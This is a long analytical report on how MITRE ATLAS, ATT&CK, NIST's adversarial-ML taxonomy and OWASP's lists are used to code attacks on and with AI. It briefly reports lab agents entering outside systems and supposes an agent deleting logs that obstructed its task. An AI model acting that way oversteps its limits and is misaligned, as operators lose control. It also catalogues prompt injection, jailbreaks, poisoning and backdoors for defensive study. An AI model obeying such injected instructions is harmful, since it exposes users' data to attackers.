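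The report could also inform MITRE's grading of context poisoning, which MITRE graded as only Demonstrated on 9 February. The next day, Microsoft published evidence of ordinary companies using the technique on the public. Whether that is enough for Realized depends on whether MITRE counts a company's marketing department as a threat actor and an attempt as an incident.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

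Anthropic applied ATT&CK to far more cases than any of these ATLAS reports covers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

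| What the attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities (T1587), mostly writing malware | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), which hides malicious code | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement, a tactic that means spreading from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

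Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet attacked anybody. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

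The codes were useful in this study. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk. Anthropic has since changed its detection systems to look for techniques associated with high scores. It also gave an earlier version of the data to the telecoms company Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. This is closer to an exchange than the ATLAS examples from OpenClaw and Microsoft.

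Guru and colleagues think ATT&CK misses what matters most. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27).

GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out an attack stage by stage and decide what to do next, with little human help. ATT&CK had codes for the individual steps but none for an AI agent that carries them out in sequence. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, concludes that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes such attackers dangerous. Anthropic is now talking to MITRE about changes, and Guru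 and colleagues propose new categories that would span the existing tactics.

This gap is partly due to how Anthropic measures risk. The score counts the model's contribution, so an attacker who leaves most of the work to Claude will tend to score highly whichever techniques are used. ATT&CK records actions, so a team of people who took the same 30 steps would get the same 30 codes.

The case for giving AI orchestration a code therefore depends on whether anyone would respond to it differently. Anthropic would, because it can see the conversation and is building detectors for this behaviour. A hospital that sees only the activity on its own network may struggle to tell whether a person or an agent is directing the attack, although unusual speed would be a clue.

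The researchers also report that every observation fitted somewhere in ATT&CK. This is weaker evidence of ATT&CK's coverage than it seems, because they selected the 832 accounts for having enough detail to map.

When Anthropic published its study in June, the fourth most common technique in it, T1562, was no longer in the current ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE had withdrawn T1562 in April 2026 and divided its contents among other codes, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*. Readers can still convert the old code, because Anthropic names the version it used and MITRE supplies a conversion table. A year-long study using ATLAS would face this problem more often, because ATLAS has monthly releases.

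### How much does Anthropic's choice count against ATLAS?

The use of ATT&CK for these accounts is weaker evidence against ATLAS adoption than it looks from the numbers. Most of these attackers used Claude to write malware or search a stolen computer, and their victims were ordinary people and networks, not AI systems. ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI. It has far too few codes for attackers who use AI as a tool to describe 482 different techniques, so anyone mapping these accounts would have chosen ATT&CK.

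ATLAS would still have been useful, because Anthropic writes that GTG-1002 manipulated Claude into taking part, which was an attack on the model. The ATLAS code for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, might well fit that step. ATLAS would also suit a study of how the 832 accounts got past Claude's refusals, which would probably help AI developers more than another count of malware techniques.

Anthropic asked MITRE to extend ATT&CK with new vocabulary for autonomous AI agents, although MITRE already has ATLAS, its catalogue for AI. This request is more of a problem for ATLAS than the mapping. It makes sense for defenders, since far more security teams work with ATT&CK, but if other developers do the same, much of the new vocabulary for AI in cyberattacks will develop outside ATLAS.

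Some of the hardest incidents to classify involve no human attacker. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the model-testing organisation METR and the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported on AI laboratories' own agents that had entered outside systems. It is unclear whether those reports use ATLAS or ATT&CK identifiers. An investigator could use ATT&CK codes to describe what an agent did on someone else's network, but both catalogues sort behaviour by an adversary's goals. If nobody ordered the intrusion, the investigator would have to explain separately where the agent's goal came from.

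### AI techniques in ATT&CK v19 and v20

ATT&CK has begun to cover AI. Positive Technologies lists two relevant additions in version 19 (April 2026), T1682 (Query Public AI Services) and T1683 (Generate Content), which has sub-techniques for written and audio-visual material. MITRE's summary of the biggest changes in that version doesn't mention AI.

Both concern attackers who use AI. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* defines T1682 as using services such as language models to help choose targets and plan operations, for example by working out who does what in a company. In MITRE's examples, the hacking group APT42 used language models to look for official email addresses, and another group, Kimsuky, used them to identify think tanks and experts to target with fraudulent emails.

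MITRE acknowledges that the victim can do little about T1682, because the attacker's questions to a chatbot never touch the victim's network. A bank, for example, can't write a detection rule for them. The company that runs the chatbot is much better placed to detect them, so the identifier will probably be most useful to firms like Anthropic when they describe what they have seen.

Up to this point, the split between the two catalogues is fairly clear, with ATT&CK covering attacks that use AI and ATLAS covering attacks on it. They overlap somewhat, since ATLAS has a code for deepfake phishing and ATT&CK now has one for generated audio and video, but few incident reports would need both.

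Version 20, from October 2026, makes the division less clear by adding a campaign, ATT&CK's term for a related set of intrusions, on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The breach belongs in ATT&CK for the same reason as Anthropic's accounts. According to VentureBeat, the attackers used Claude, and the victims included 195 million taxpayers whose records are now held by unknown people.

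But MITRE also describes the new techniques as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". "AI-enabled" presumably means that the attacker uses AI, and "AI-focused" may mean that the attacker targets AI, which is ATLAS's subject. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide for security exams, advertises "9 new additions, including AI prompt injection". The nine aren't all about AI. They are probably all the additions to ATT&CK's Enterprise section in version 20, which gained five techniques and four sub-techniques. If Rees is right about prompt injection, ATT&CK now has its own code for the best-known attack in ATLAS.

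For that attack, teams could use either catalogue. A security team with years of ATT&CK charts and rules could record a hijacked chatbot without adopting ATLAS, and many would probably do so. ATLAS would still have an advantage where its entries are more detailed. For example, it has separate codes for direct, indirect and triggered prompt injection, and for techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory. Those details matter to the engineers who repair the agent, but the person writing the first incident report may not have them yet.

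MITRE owns both catalogues and could make the choice less important by linking their codes. The ATLAS data file already has a field for such links, though the July record for AML.T0051 had no link. Links would let software match reports that describe the same kind of attack under different codes.

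## Do governments and standards bodies use the identifiers or only cite ATLAS?

The US government's main reference work on attacks against AI cites ATLAS for examples but uses its own codes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies these attacks for NIST, the US standards agency. Its main text mentions ATLAS twice, both times without a technique identifier. Indirect prompt injection, which is AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, is NISTAML.015 in the NIST scheme.

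Governments can spread a vocabulary in a way that vendors can't, by requiring companies to use it. A regulator could, for example, require an ATLAS code on its incident form. No such form has turned up so far, and the clearest use of ATLAS codes in a standards document comes from a volunteer community.

### What NIST takes from ATLAS

Vassilev and colleagues first mention ATLAS in a section on real-world evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. They refer to ATLAS for four cases. Palo Alto Networks reported two of them, both attacks against detectors of malicious network activity. The third is a universal bypass of Cylance's malware detector. In the fourth, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. Vassilev and colleagues note that all four were demonstrations by researchers.

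The second mention is about poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from. In this case, someone submitted many slightly different samples from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family. Both mentions cite ATLAS for its case studies, and neither includes its technique codes.

Both mentions are in the chapter on predictive AI. The chapter on generative AI doesn't name ATLAS but probably draws on it for some defences. Vassilev and colleagues suggest publishing less information about a system, releasing fewer model files, limiting the number of queries, and returning less detail with each answer. All four suggestions match ATLAS mitigations, and the sources cited for them are very likely MITRE pages, because their reference numbers come directly after the one for ATLAS in an alphabetical bibliography. NIST therefore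 seems to value ATLAS as a source, even though it doesn't use ATLAS to name attacks.

### NIST's own index of attacks

NIST added its codes in the 2025 edition and announced them as an index for "fine-grain definition and navigation". In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, his slides for a software security forum, Vassilev (2025) says the index should let people refer to a specific attack or mitigation, help companies build products that check compliance, and help universities plan courses. He also mentions a future API that would let other programs query the taxonomy.

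ATLAS identifiers could serve most of these purposes. Vassilev and colleagues also want to establish "a common language" for the field, which is almost exactly MITRE's aim for ATLAS. NIST's index therefore competes with ATLAS as well as citing it.

The index has 23 attack codes in five groups:

| Group | What it covers | An attack in the group |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.01, Availability Violations | Stopping other people from using the system | Energy-latency (NISTAML.014), which makes the model waste time and power |
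| NISTAML.02, Integrity Violations | Making the system produce what the attacker wants | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| NISTAML.03, Privacy Compromises | Getting at restricted information | Membership inference (NISTAML.033), which reveals whether a record was in the training data |
| NISTAML.04, Misuse Violations | Getting round the owner's limits on use | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) |
| NISTAML.05, Supply Chain Attacks | Attacking through a supplier's model or code | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |

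Unlike the first four groups, the fifth is a method of attack rather than a goal. An attacker who poisons a supplier's model still has a goal, such as making it give wrong answers or reveal private data.

Besides the attacker's goal, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's design and internal values, while a "black-box" attacker can do little more than send questions and read the answers. These distinctions matter to researchers because a defence that works against an attacker who knows little about the model often fails against one who knows more.

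### One attack under both schemes

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a model built into an email program forwards messages to the attacker's inbox. This is nearly the same as the attack in which an email's hidden instruction makes an AI assistant send out a customer list.

| Question | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| How did the instruction get in? | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | AML.T0051.001, Indirect |
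| What did the assistant then do? | NISTAML.039, Compromising connected resources | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| What did the attacker want? | NISTAML.03, Privacy Compromises | AML.TA0010, Exfiltration |
| What did the attacker have to control? | Something the model reads, which NIST calls "resource control" | The description of the sub-technique explains this |
| What is the evidence? | Research papers | A maturity grade and case studies |

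The first three rows match well enough that a program could convert one set of codes into the other. NIST adds a standard term for what the attacker had to control, which helps with system design. For example, a company that knows indirect injection depends on resource control can check who is able to change each source its assistant reads.

ATLAS provides better evidence for its techniques than NIST does. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that republishes ATLAS entries, shows AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) alongside HiddenLayer's demonstration against OpenClaw and a defence, logging the model's inputs. A security team can read the case to see how the attack unfolded. NIST relies on a small amount of academic work. Vassilev and colleagues cite the same research paper for seven of the ten techniques they list under indirect prompt injection.

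Other attacks convert less neatly. NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, so it falls under NISTAML.018 with other prompts that a user types. ATLAS has separate codes for direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) and jailbreaks (AML.T0054). Converting either ATLAS code to NIST's scheme is easy, but a program can't determine the right ATLAS code from NISTAML.018 alone. NIST's group for misuse would be a clue if the report included it.

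Neither NIST's code for indirect injection, NISTAML.015, nor ATLAS's AML.T0051 indicates the attacker's goal. The index lists NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hidden instruction can make an assistant get stuck in a loop, give false answers or leak data.

### A taxonomy of attacks and a catalogue of behaviour

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by their nature, while ATLAS lists actions attackers take, which people can arrange in sequence to describe a whole intrusion. The difference is clearest when an attack has several steps.

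Suppose the attacker logs in with a stolen password and then plants the hidden instruction in the company's files. ATLAS has a code for the login (AML.T0012), but NIST has none, because Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit how machine learning works and leave ordinary attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. An investigator who used only NIST's codes could not record the login, though changing the stolen password may be the most urgent fix.

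NIST's approach is more useful to the people who build models. Suppose someone poisons the data that a hospital uses to train a model to read X-rays. Vassilev and colleagues would ask what the poison does:

- With **availability poisoning** (NISTAML.013), the model gets worse at reading all X-rays. The hospital would usually notice this in its ordinary accuracy figures.
- With **targeted poisoning** (NISTAML.024), the model misreads a few X-rays that the attacker has chosen. Overall accuracy may barely change, and Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against.
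- With **backdoor poisoning** (NISTAML.023), the model misreads any X-ray that contains a particular mark. Tests on X-rays without the mark can look normal.

The hospital's engineers need to know which of these they face, because monitoring accuracy would work against the first but probably not the other two. Someone investigating the break-in cares more about how the attacker reached the training data.

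The two schemes would therefore work well together, but the 2025 edition has no table that converts between them. Readers have to match the codes themselves, and they won't all match them the same way.

### The index isn't ready for software yet

NIST's codes have some faults that would cause trouble in the compliance-checking products Vassilev has in mind.

NIST gives model poisoning three codes, depending on whether it harms availability (NISTAML.011), harms integrity (NISTAML.026), or comes through a supplier (NISTAML.051), but gives indirect prompt injection a single code whatever it harms. A program could therefore work out the type of harm from the code for model poisoning but not from the code for indirect prompt injection.

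The text and the index also disagree. Vassilev and colleagues use NISTAML.016 for attacks on availability through indirect injection and NISTAML.017 for instructions that make the model waste time. Neither code is in the index, so a product that loaded its list of valid codes from there would reject both. The index lists NISTAML.037 under privacy as "Training Data Attacks", but in the text it marks a passage about attacks during training in general, mostly poisoning.

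In June 2025, NIST added a notice to its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, reporting an error on page x, where the index begins. NIST planned to address the error in a possible later update.

ATLAS also has mistakes, such as the wrong code in its entry on stolen session cookies, but MITRE can correct them in the next monthly release. Vassilev's slides describe NIST's taxonomy as "maintained annually", but 20 months passed between the 2025 edition and the draft of the next one. A slow schedule does help anyone writing a contract or a course, since the codes won't change halfway through.

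### The 2026 draft moves into agents

NIST published the draft as SP 2400-102 on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. It has the same title as the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and its five authors, including Hamin (2026), all worked on that edition. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them, again for "fine-grain referencing".

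This was a large gap, since the 2025 edition's section on the security of agents has only two paragraphs and no codes specific to agents. ATLAS has grown mostly by adding techniques for attacks on agents. An American company that runs agents will soon have two official-looking sets of codes to choose from for the same attacks, as well as OWASP's list.

It is unclear whether the draft cites ATLAS or links its new codes to ATLAS techniques. The comment period would be a good time to ask for such links, because adding a column to a draft is much easier than matching two schemes already built into companies' products.

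NIST does adjust its terms to match those of other organizations. Vassilev told SC Media that his team had renamed its "Abuse" class "Misuse", partly to match other standards from NIST and elsewhere (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*). According to his 2025 slides, NIST was working with OWASP's generative AI project on agent security. The slides don't mention ATLAS, so the new index may be closer to OWASP's categories than to MITRE's.

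The draft also shows why fixed codes are useful. NIST now writes "SI systems" where it used to write "AI systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. A search of government documents for "AI agent" will miss some of the newer ones, but a search for NISTAML.015 would still work if NIST keeps the number.

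### US guidance uses codes for defences

NIST's other work on AI security is mostly about what an organisation should do, so it uses a different kind of code. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes one example, a December 2025 draft (IR 8596) that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) to AI. The framework divides security work into six functions, such as Protect and Recover, and breaks these into smaller outcomes. For each outcome, the draft discusses what changes when an organisation protects AI, defends itself with AI or faces attackers who use AI, and proposes a priority from 1 to 3.

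A security manager can use this to plan next year's budget without knowing any attack techniques. ATLAS would help with the earlier step of deciding what attackers are likely to do. It is unclear whether the draft mentions ATLAS for that purpose.

Some practitioners also organise their work without ATLAS. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser presents a grid he wrote with Sounil Yu, which has eight kinds of AI asset as rows and the six CSF functions as columns. He introduces it by explaining what IR 8596, OWASP's list for language models and the management standard ISO 42001 each contribute, but doesn't include ATLAS. This is weak evidence, since Zeltser also offers a tool that matches the grid to other frameworks.

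The newest US guidance on AI agents, published in October 2026 by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), covers incidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies refer to CSF outcomes throughout. The agencies evidently think guidance should include codes, and here they chose codes that identify defences.

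ATLAS would have been a poor fit anyway because the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. An attacker's instructions count as instructions. If an agent deletes a company's logs because of a hidden prompt on a web page, an investigator could record the prompt injection as AML.T0051.001, but the agencies wouldn't treat it as the main cause of a control incident. If the agent deletes the logs because they were in the way of its task, there is no attacker whose actions ATLAS could describe.

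So a sensible first question for investigators is whether anybody told the agent to do it. The answer may take a while to find and can change the incident's category.

### An opening in incident reports

NIST's plans for incident reporting are the best opportunity for ATLAS to be adopted in the US government. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. They discussed common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. ATLAS already provides consistent terms for many attacks on AI systems.

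NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. An ATLAS field on an incident form would suit many Part A incidents. For Part B incidents, people would often leave the field empty or, worse, fill it in only because it was on the form.

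It is unclear whether NIST is considering ATLAS for either part. The agency has its own attack codes and may prefer them. But an incident report has to describe events in order, and ATLAS is better suited to that.

Participants also warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and computers may not record a prompt injection. A company without a record of what its agent read can't know whether the instruction came from a user or a web page. If a form required a precise code, the company would have to guess. A good form would let it enter AML.T0051 without a sub-technique, or "unknown".

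### Guidance outside the United States

The UK has a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI has built a standard on it. Australia, Singapore, Japan and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have also published guidance. It is unclear whether any of these documents includes ATLAS technique codes.

If the ETSI standard includes ATLAS codes, they could reach many suppliers, because buyers can write a standard into a contract more easily than general advice. Japan's guide is for red teams, who have a practical reason to name the technique they tested. If even that guide left the codes out, it would suggest that the guide treats ATLAS as background reading. Singapore's addendum on agents would help show whether governments use the newer techniques or only the well-known code for prompt injection.

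### OWASP prints ATLAS codes, but keeps its own

OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications includes ATLAS identifiers. In the 2025 edition, the entry for prompt injection (LLM01) ends with a short list of related frameworks, which maps the entry to AML.T0051.000 (direct injection), AML.T0051.001 (indirect injection) and AML.T0054 (jailbreaks). Independent writers have made fuller tables linking the OWASP list to ATLAS.

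OWASP puts the ATLAS codes after the description, the advice and the examples, which shows that it treats them as further reading. A developer can fix the problem from OWASP's advice without opening ATLAS.

This division of work is reasonable because a developer with an afternoon to check a new chatbot can get through OWASP's ten risks but not all of ATLAS, and LLM01 is enough to make them consider prompt injection.

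OWASP's codes are less suitable for long-term records because the numbers are positions in a ranking. LLM02 meant insecure handling of a model's output in the first edition, but in the 2025 edition it means disclosure of sensitive information. A company that counted LLM02 findings over three years without noting the edition would combine two different problems. MITRE also renames and removes techniques, but it doesn't renumber the whole catalogue whenever its priorities change.

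OWASP has a separate top ten for AI agents, which Adversa AI used to advertise its OpenClaw tool. It is unclear whether OWASP added ATLAS codes to that list. The codes would be more useful there, because an attack on an agent tends to have more steps than a bad answer from a chatbot, and a single risk category can't show the order of those steps.

### RAID-AI offers three ways to label an attack

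RAID-AI, a free tool from October 2026, helps organisations judge how well they would cope with ransomware attacks on their AI systems. It places ATLAS alongside the two main alternatives. Behnaz Karimi developed it over two years with Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, and the two jointly lead an OWASP project to list the components of AI systems.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, staff go through a list of controls in the tool's web console and rate each one from zero to five. Some controls are general, such as recovery and training, and others are specific to AI, such as those for data and tools. The tool then shows the results on a dashboard and produces a PDF report of the weak points.

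RAID-AI matches the controls to two US government frameworks, NIST's CSF and a set of performance goals from CISA. For attacks, it offers ATT&CK, ATLAS and "NIST Adversarial", which is presumably NIST's taxonomy. The American guidance also uses government codes for defences and can use MITRE's for attacks.

Users who are offered three attack schemes need to know how they differ. Karimi mentions an alleged attack on the drug company Novo Nordisk in June 2026, in which hackers claimed to have stolen AI models. A user recording such a theft might choose Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) from NIST's index, but that would be wrong if the hackers had copied the files from a server. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for working out a model's design or internal values by sending it questions. ATLAS has a technique for stealing files by ordinary hacking, Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), and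 ATT&CK would cover the break-in.

RAID-AI is good evidence that two specialists outside MITRE consider ATLAS a standard choice. It is weaker evidence about the organisations that use the tool, because they can complete the whole assessment without caring which attack scheme appears on the dashboard. A RAID-AI report is also not an audit against ATLAS, because the tool doesn't connect to a company's systems and its results depend entirely on what staff enter, which nobody checks.

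### Does anyone have to use the identifiers?

None of these documents is known to require an ATLAS identifier.

| Document | Issuer and date | Status | Where ATLAS appears | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) | NIST, March 2025 | Voluntary | Sections 2.2.4 (page 16) and 2.3.5 (page 27), as a source of cases | Mention |
| Its successor (SP 2400-102) | NIST, November 2026 | Draft | Unclear | Unclear |
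| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST, December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Unclear | Unclear |
| Practices for AI incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear |
| Top ten for language-model applications | OWASP, 2025 edition | Community list | Related frameworks at the end of an entry | Mapping |
| RAID-AI | Karimi and Govindarajulu, October 2026 | Free self-assessment | One of three attack schemes | Mapping, if it shows the codes |

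Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's taxonomy doesn't create any legal standard or requirement, and that NIST's guidance is voluntary. Vassilev's hope for compliance-checking products is a little odd, given that nobody has to comply. He may be thinking of later uses of the taxonomy. NIST wants it to inform other standards, and a customer can make a voluntary document binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract.

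ATLAS could become compulsory in the same way, without any new law. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident reporting and supplier responsibilities. A hospital that buys an AI assistant could require the supplier to report any successful attack and include the ATLAS technique's identifier and name, the tactic and the ATLAS release. The hospital could then check whether its other AI products were vulnerable to the same technique.

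If a contract didn't name the ATLAS release, its codes would be hard to interpret later, because about 60 releases would come out over a five-year term. An audit against ATLAS would have to name a release for the same reason.

Compulsory codes also tend to produce careless answers. A supplier in a hurry could write AML.T0051 for every incident that involved a prompt, and the customer would learn almost nothing. The hospital would do better to ask for a plain description of the attack, plus the identifier if the supplier knows it, which would produce fewer codes but more carefully chosen ones.

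A government that wanted attack codes in its own forms would have to choose between NIST's scheme and MITRE's. NIST's would be the natural choice for an American agency because it comes from the government and changes slowly. But US agencies used MITRE's ATT&CK codes in their joint warning about Volt Typhoon, so MITRE's ownership of ATLAS shouldn't stop an agency from using ATLAS codes in a warning about an attack on an AI system.

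## What do researchers do with ATLAS in their papers?

Researchers mostly describe ATLAS in a paragraph of background and then use other labels in their own work. Of eleven recent papers that name ATLAS, seven mention it without using it, and three of those also describe perceived gaps in it. Two papers list their own categories alongside ATLAS entries, and two use ATLAS records as data.

The eleven papers came from nine searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Each search combined "MITRE ATLAS" or the prefix AML.T with a topic: mappings, multi-agent systems, assigning codes automatically (two searches), dataset labels, AI incidents, scanners for agent tools, gaps, and attack graphs. The searches covered papers from June 2024 onwards, and those found date from January 2025 to October 2026.

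Six of the eleven papers were read closely, so some of the other five may use ATLAS more than this count suggests. Four of the six were known before the searches began. The search engine matches meaning instead of exact text, so it may have missed papers full of codes. The sample shows what kinds of use exist, but it is too small to show how common each one is.

### Papers that only describe ATLAS

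In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange ask how organisations should collect and share information about attacks on AI. They consider ATLAS more suitable for daily security work than several rival sources because it can go directly into the data feeds that security teams exchange. Although few subjects need shared codes more, their account of ATLAS is only two short paragraphs, which compare it with ATT&CK and include no technique codes.

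Their introduction also cites an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". The figure is suspect because MITRE's own case studies had only reached AML.CS0051 a month earlier, so they can't be the source of 500 attacks. Perhaps somebody else published a dataset under the ATLAS name.

Krawczyk and colleagues describe how optional labels go unused in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 incidents. The database has fields for classifying each incident under several schemes, but these are empty in most reports, which give only basics such as the title, the date and who was harmed. An ATLAS field on an incident form could easily be left empty too.

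Other papers use ATLAS even less and only mention it. *CORTEX* (2025), which is about scoring AI risks, describes ATLAS as a good source of threat intelligence that doesn't score anything. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) paraphrases the ATLAS tactics in an appendix, presumably for readers who know AI safety but not computer security. The red-teaming review by Srivastava and colleagues also counts as a mention, because it recommends ATLAS techniques without giving their codes.

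### A Japanese list of attacks beside ATLAS codes

The clearest mapping in the sample comes from a government body. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, wrote a guide to eleven types of attack for Japan's AI Safety Institute, aimed at people who aren't specialists in AI security. They match their own list to ATLAS codes, and part of the result looks like this:

| Attack in the guide | ATLAS codes |
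|---|---|
| Model extraction | AML.T0024.002 |
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000 |
| Evasion | AML.T0015, AML.T0031, AML.T0043 |
| Energy-latency | AML.T0034, AML.T0043 |
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051, AML.T0054, AML.T0056, AML.T0070 |
| Code injection | AML.T0011.000, AML.T0018.001 |

The table is better for finding the ATLAS entries for an attack than for identifying an attack from its ATLAS entry. A reader who looks up "energy-latency" finds two ATLAS entries, but a program given only AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data, can't determine whether the attacker wanted to fool the model or waste its computing power.

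Kiribuchi and colleagues made a similar table for NIST's codes, so their paper can also be used to roughly match NIST codes to ATLAS codes. NIST's own 2025 edition has no such mapping. The match is exact for membership inference, where NISTAML.033 corresponds to AML.T0024.000. For prompt injection, the paper lists six NIST codes and four ATLAS codes without showing which ones correspond.

They also name five attacks that they didn't find in ATLAS:

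- **Attribute inference** means working out a hidden fact about a person whose data trained the model.
- **Property inference** means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it.
- **Prompt stealing** means reconstructing somebody's prompt from what the model produced.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning** means training a finished model further so that it misbehaves, for example by dropping its refusals.
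- **Rowhammer** means changing bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing the memory cells next to them.

A hospital that used only ATLAS to plan its defences might never consider property inference, even though such an attack could reveal how many of the patients in its training data have a certain disease. Leaving out Rowhammer would be easier to defend, because it is an old attack on computer memory that also works on computers without AI.

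The guide uses the ATLAS codes in its discussion of related work to show how the Japanese list differs from earlier ones. It then organises its explanations by its own letters, A to K.

### ATLAS as a source of data

Researchers can also treat ATLAS as a collection of attacks to analyse. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses all 26 attacks that ATLAS held when the researchers collected their data. They recorded each phase of an attack as a tactic and each step as a technique, then combined the results with attacks from the research literature. MITRE had already split its case studies into labelled steps, which saved the researchers much of the work.

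An earlier study, cited by Krawczyk and colleagues, drew 89 real attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. It found that convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, were among the most frequent targets. Both studies' results depend on which cases ATLAS includes. Somebody has to report a case and MITRE has to accept it, so a common target in the data may just be one that researchers like to attack.

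Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, use the links between ATLAS and ATT&CK instead of the case studies. They collected 1,214 records of ATT&CK techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that target healthcare. From these they picked 42 techniques for hospitals to learn to detect first. They then asked whether the same techniques threaten clinical AI, such as a model that helps with diagnosis.

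To answer this, they used the 33 links to ATT&CK in version 5.5.0 of ATLAS. They counted an ATT&CK technique as a threat to clinical AI if MITRE had linked it to an ATLAS technique. Where MITRE had no link, they made their own match at the level of tactics, which they say is an inference. Their table of the 23 most widely used priority techniques marks 6 as linked by MITRE and 17 as inferred.

Rahi and colleagues conclude that hospitals need no separate AI detection programme for their top-priority techniques. The links between ATLAS and ATT&CK are weak evidence for this. A link shows that both catalogues have an entry for the same behaviour, often because MITRE copied the entry from ATT&CK when it built ATLAS. It doesn't show that any of the 44 attackers has targeted a hospital's AI.

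Their main example only loosely fits the link it relies on. They link the ATT&CK technique Tool (T1588.002), which covers obtaining a tool, to AML.T0016.001, but their example describes an attacker who plants a sabotaged model in a public repository. The Japanese table has a closer code for that attack, AML.T0010.003, which covers a model compromised through a supplier.

The advice may still be sensible. An attacker who logs in to a hospital's AI server with a stolen password looks much like one who logs in to its email server, so the same detection rule should work for both.

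### What researchers find missing

Only one paper in the sample measures ATLAS's gaps. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They found that ATLAS covered 52.8% of the threats. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative covered the most, at 65.3%.

The researchers began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats from it, and one certified specialist in AI agents did the first review. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, and every framework got a score from 1 to 3 on each.

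The percentages are hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which seems impossible if the leader covers 65.3% of the whole. The two claims would be consistent if each percentage is the average score divided by the maximum of 3. In that case ATLAS averaged about 1.58, and a framework that scored the minimum of 1 on everything would still get 33%. Counting the minimum as zero would reduce ATLAS to about 29% and OWASP's initiative to 48%.

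The choice of threats also puts ATLAS at a disadvantage. The researchers told the AI model to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system, so the list leaves out much of what older frameworks handle best. It also includes problems that aren't attacks. One of the nine categories is non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. Non-determinism has no obvious place in ATLAS, which catalogues attacker behaviour.

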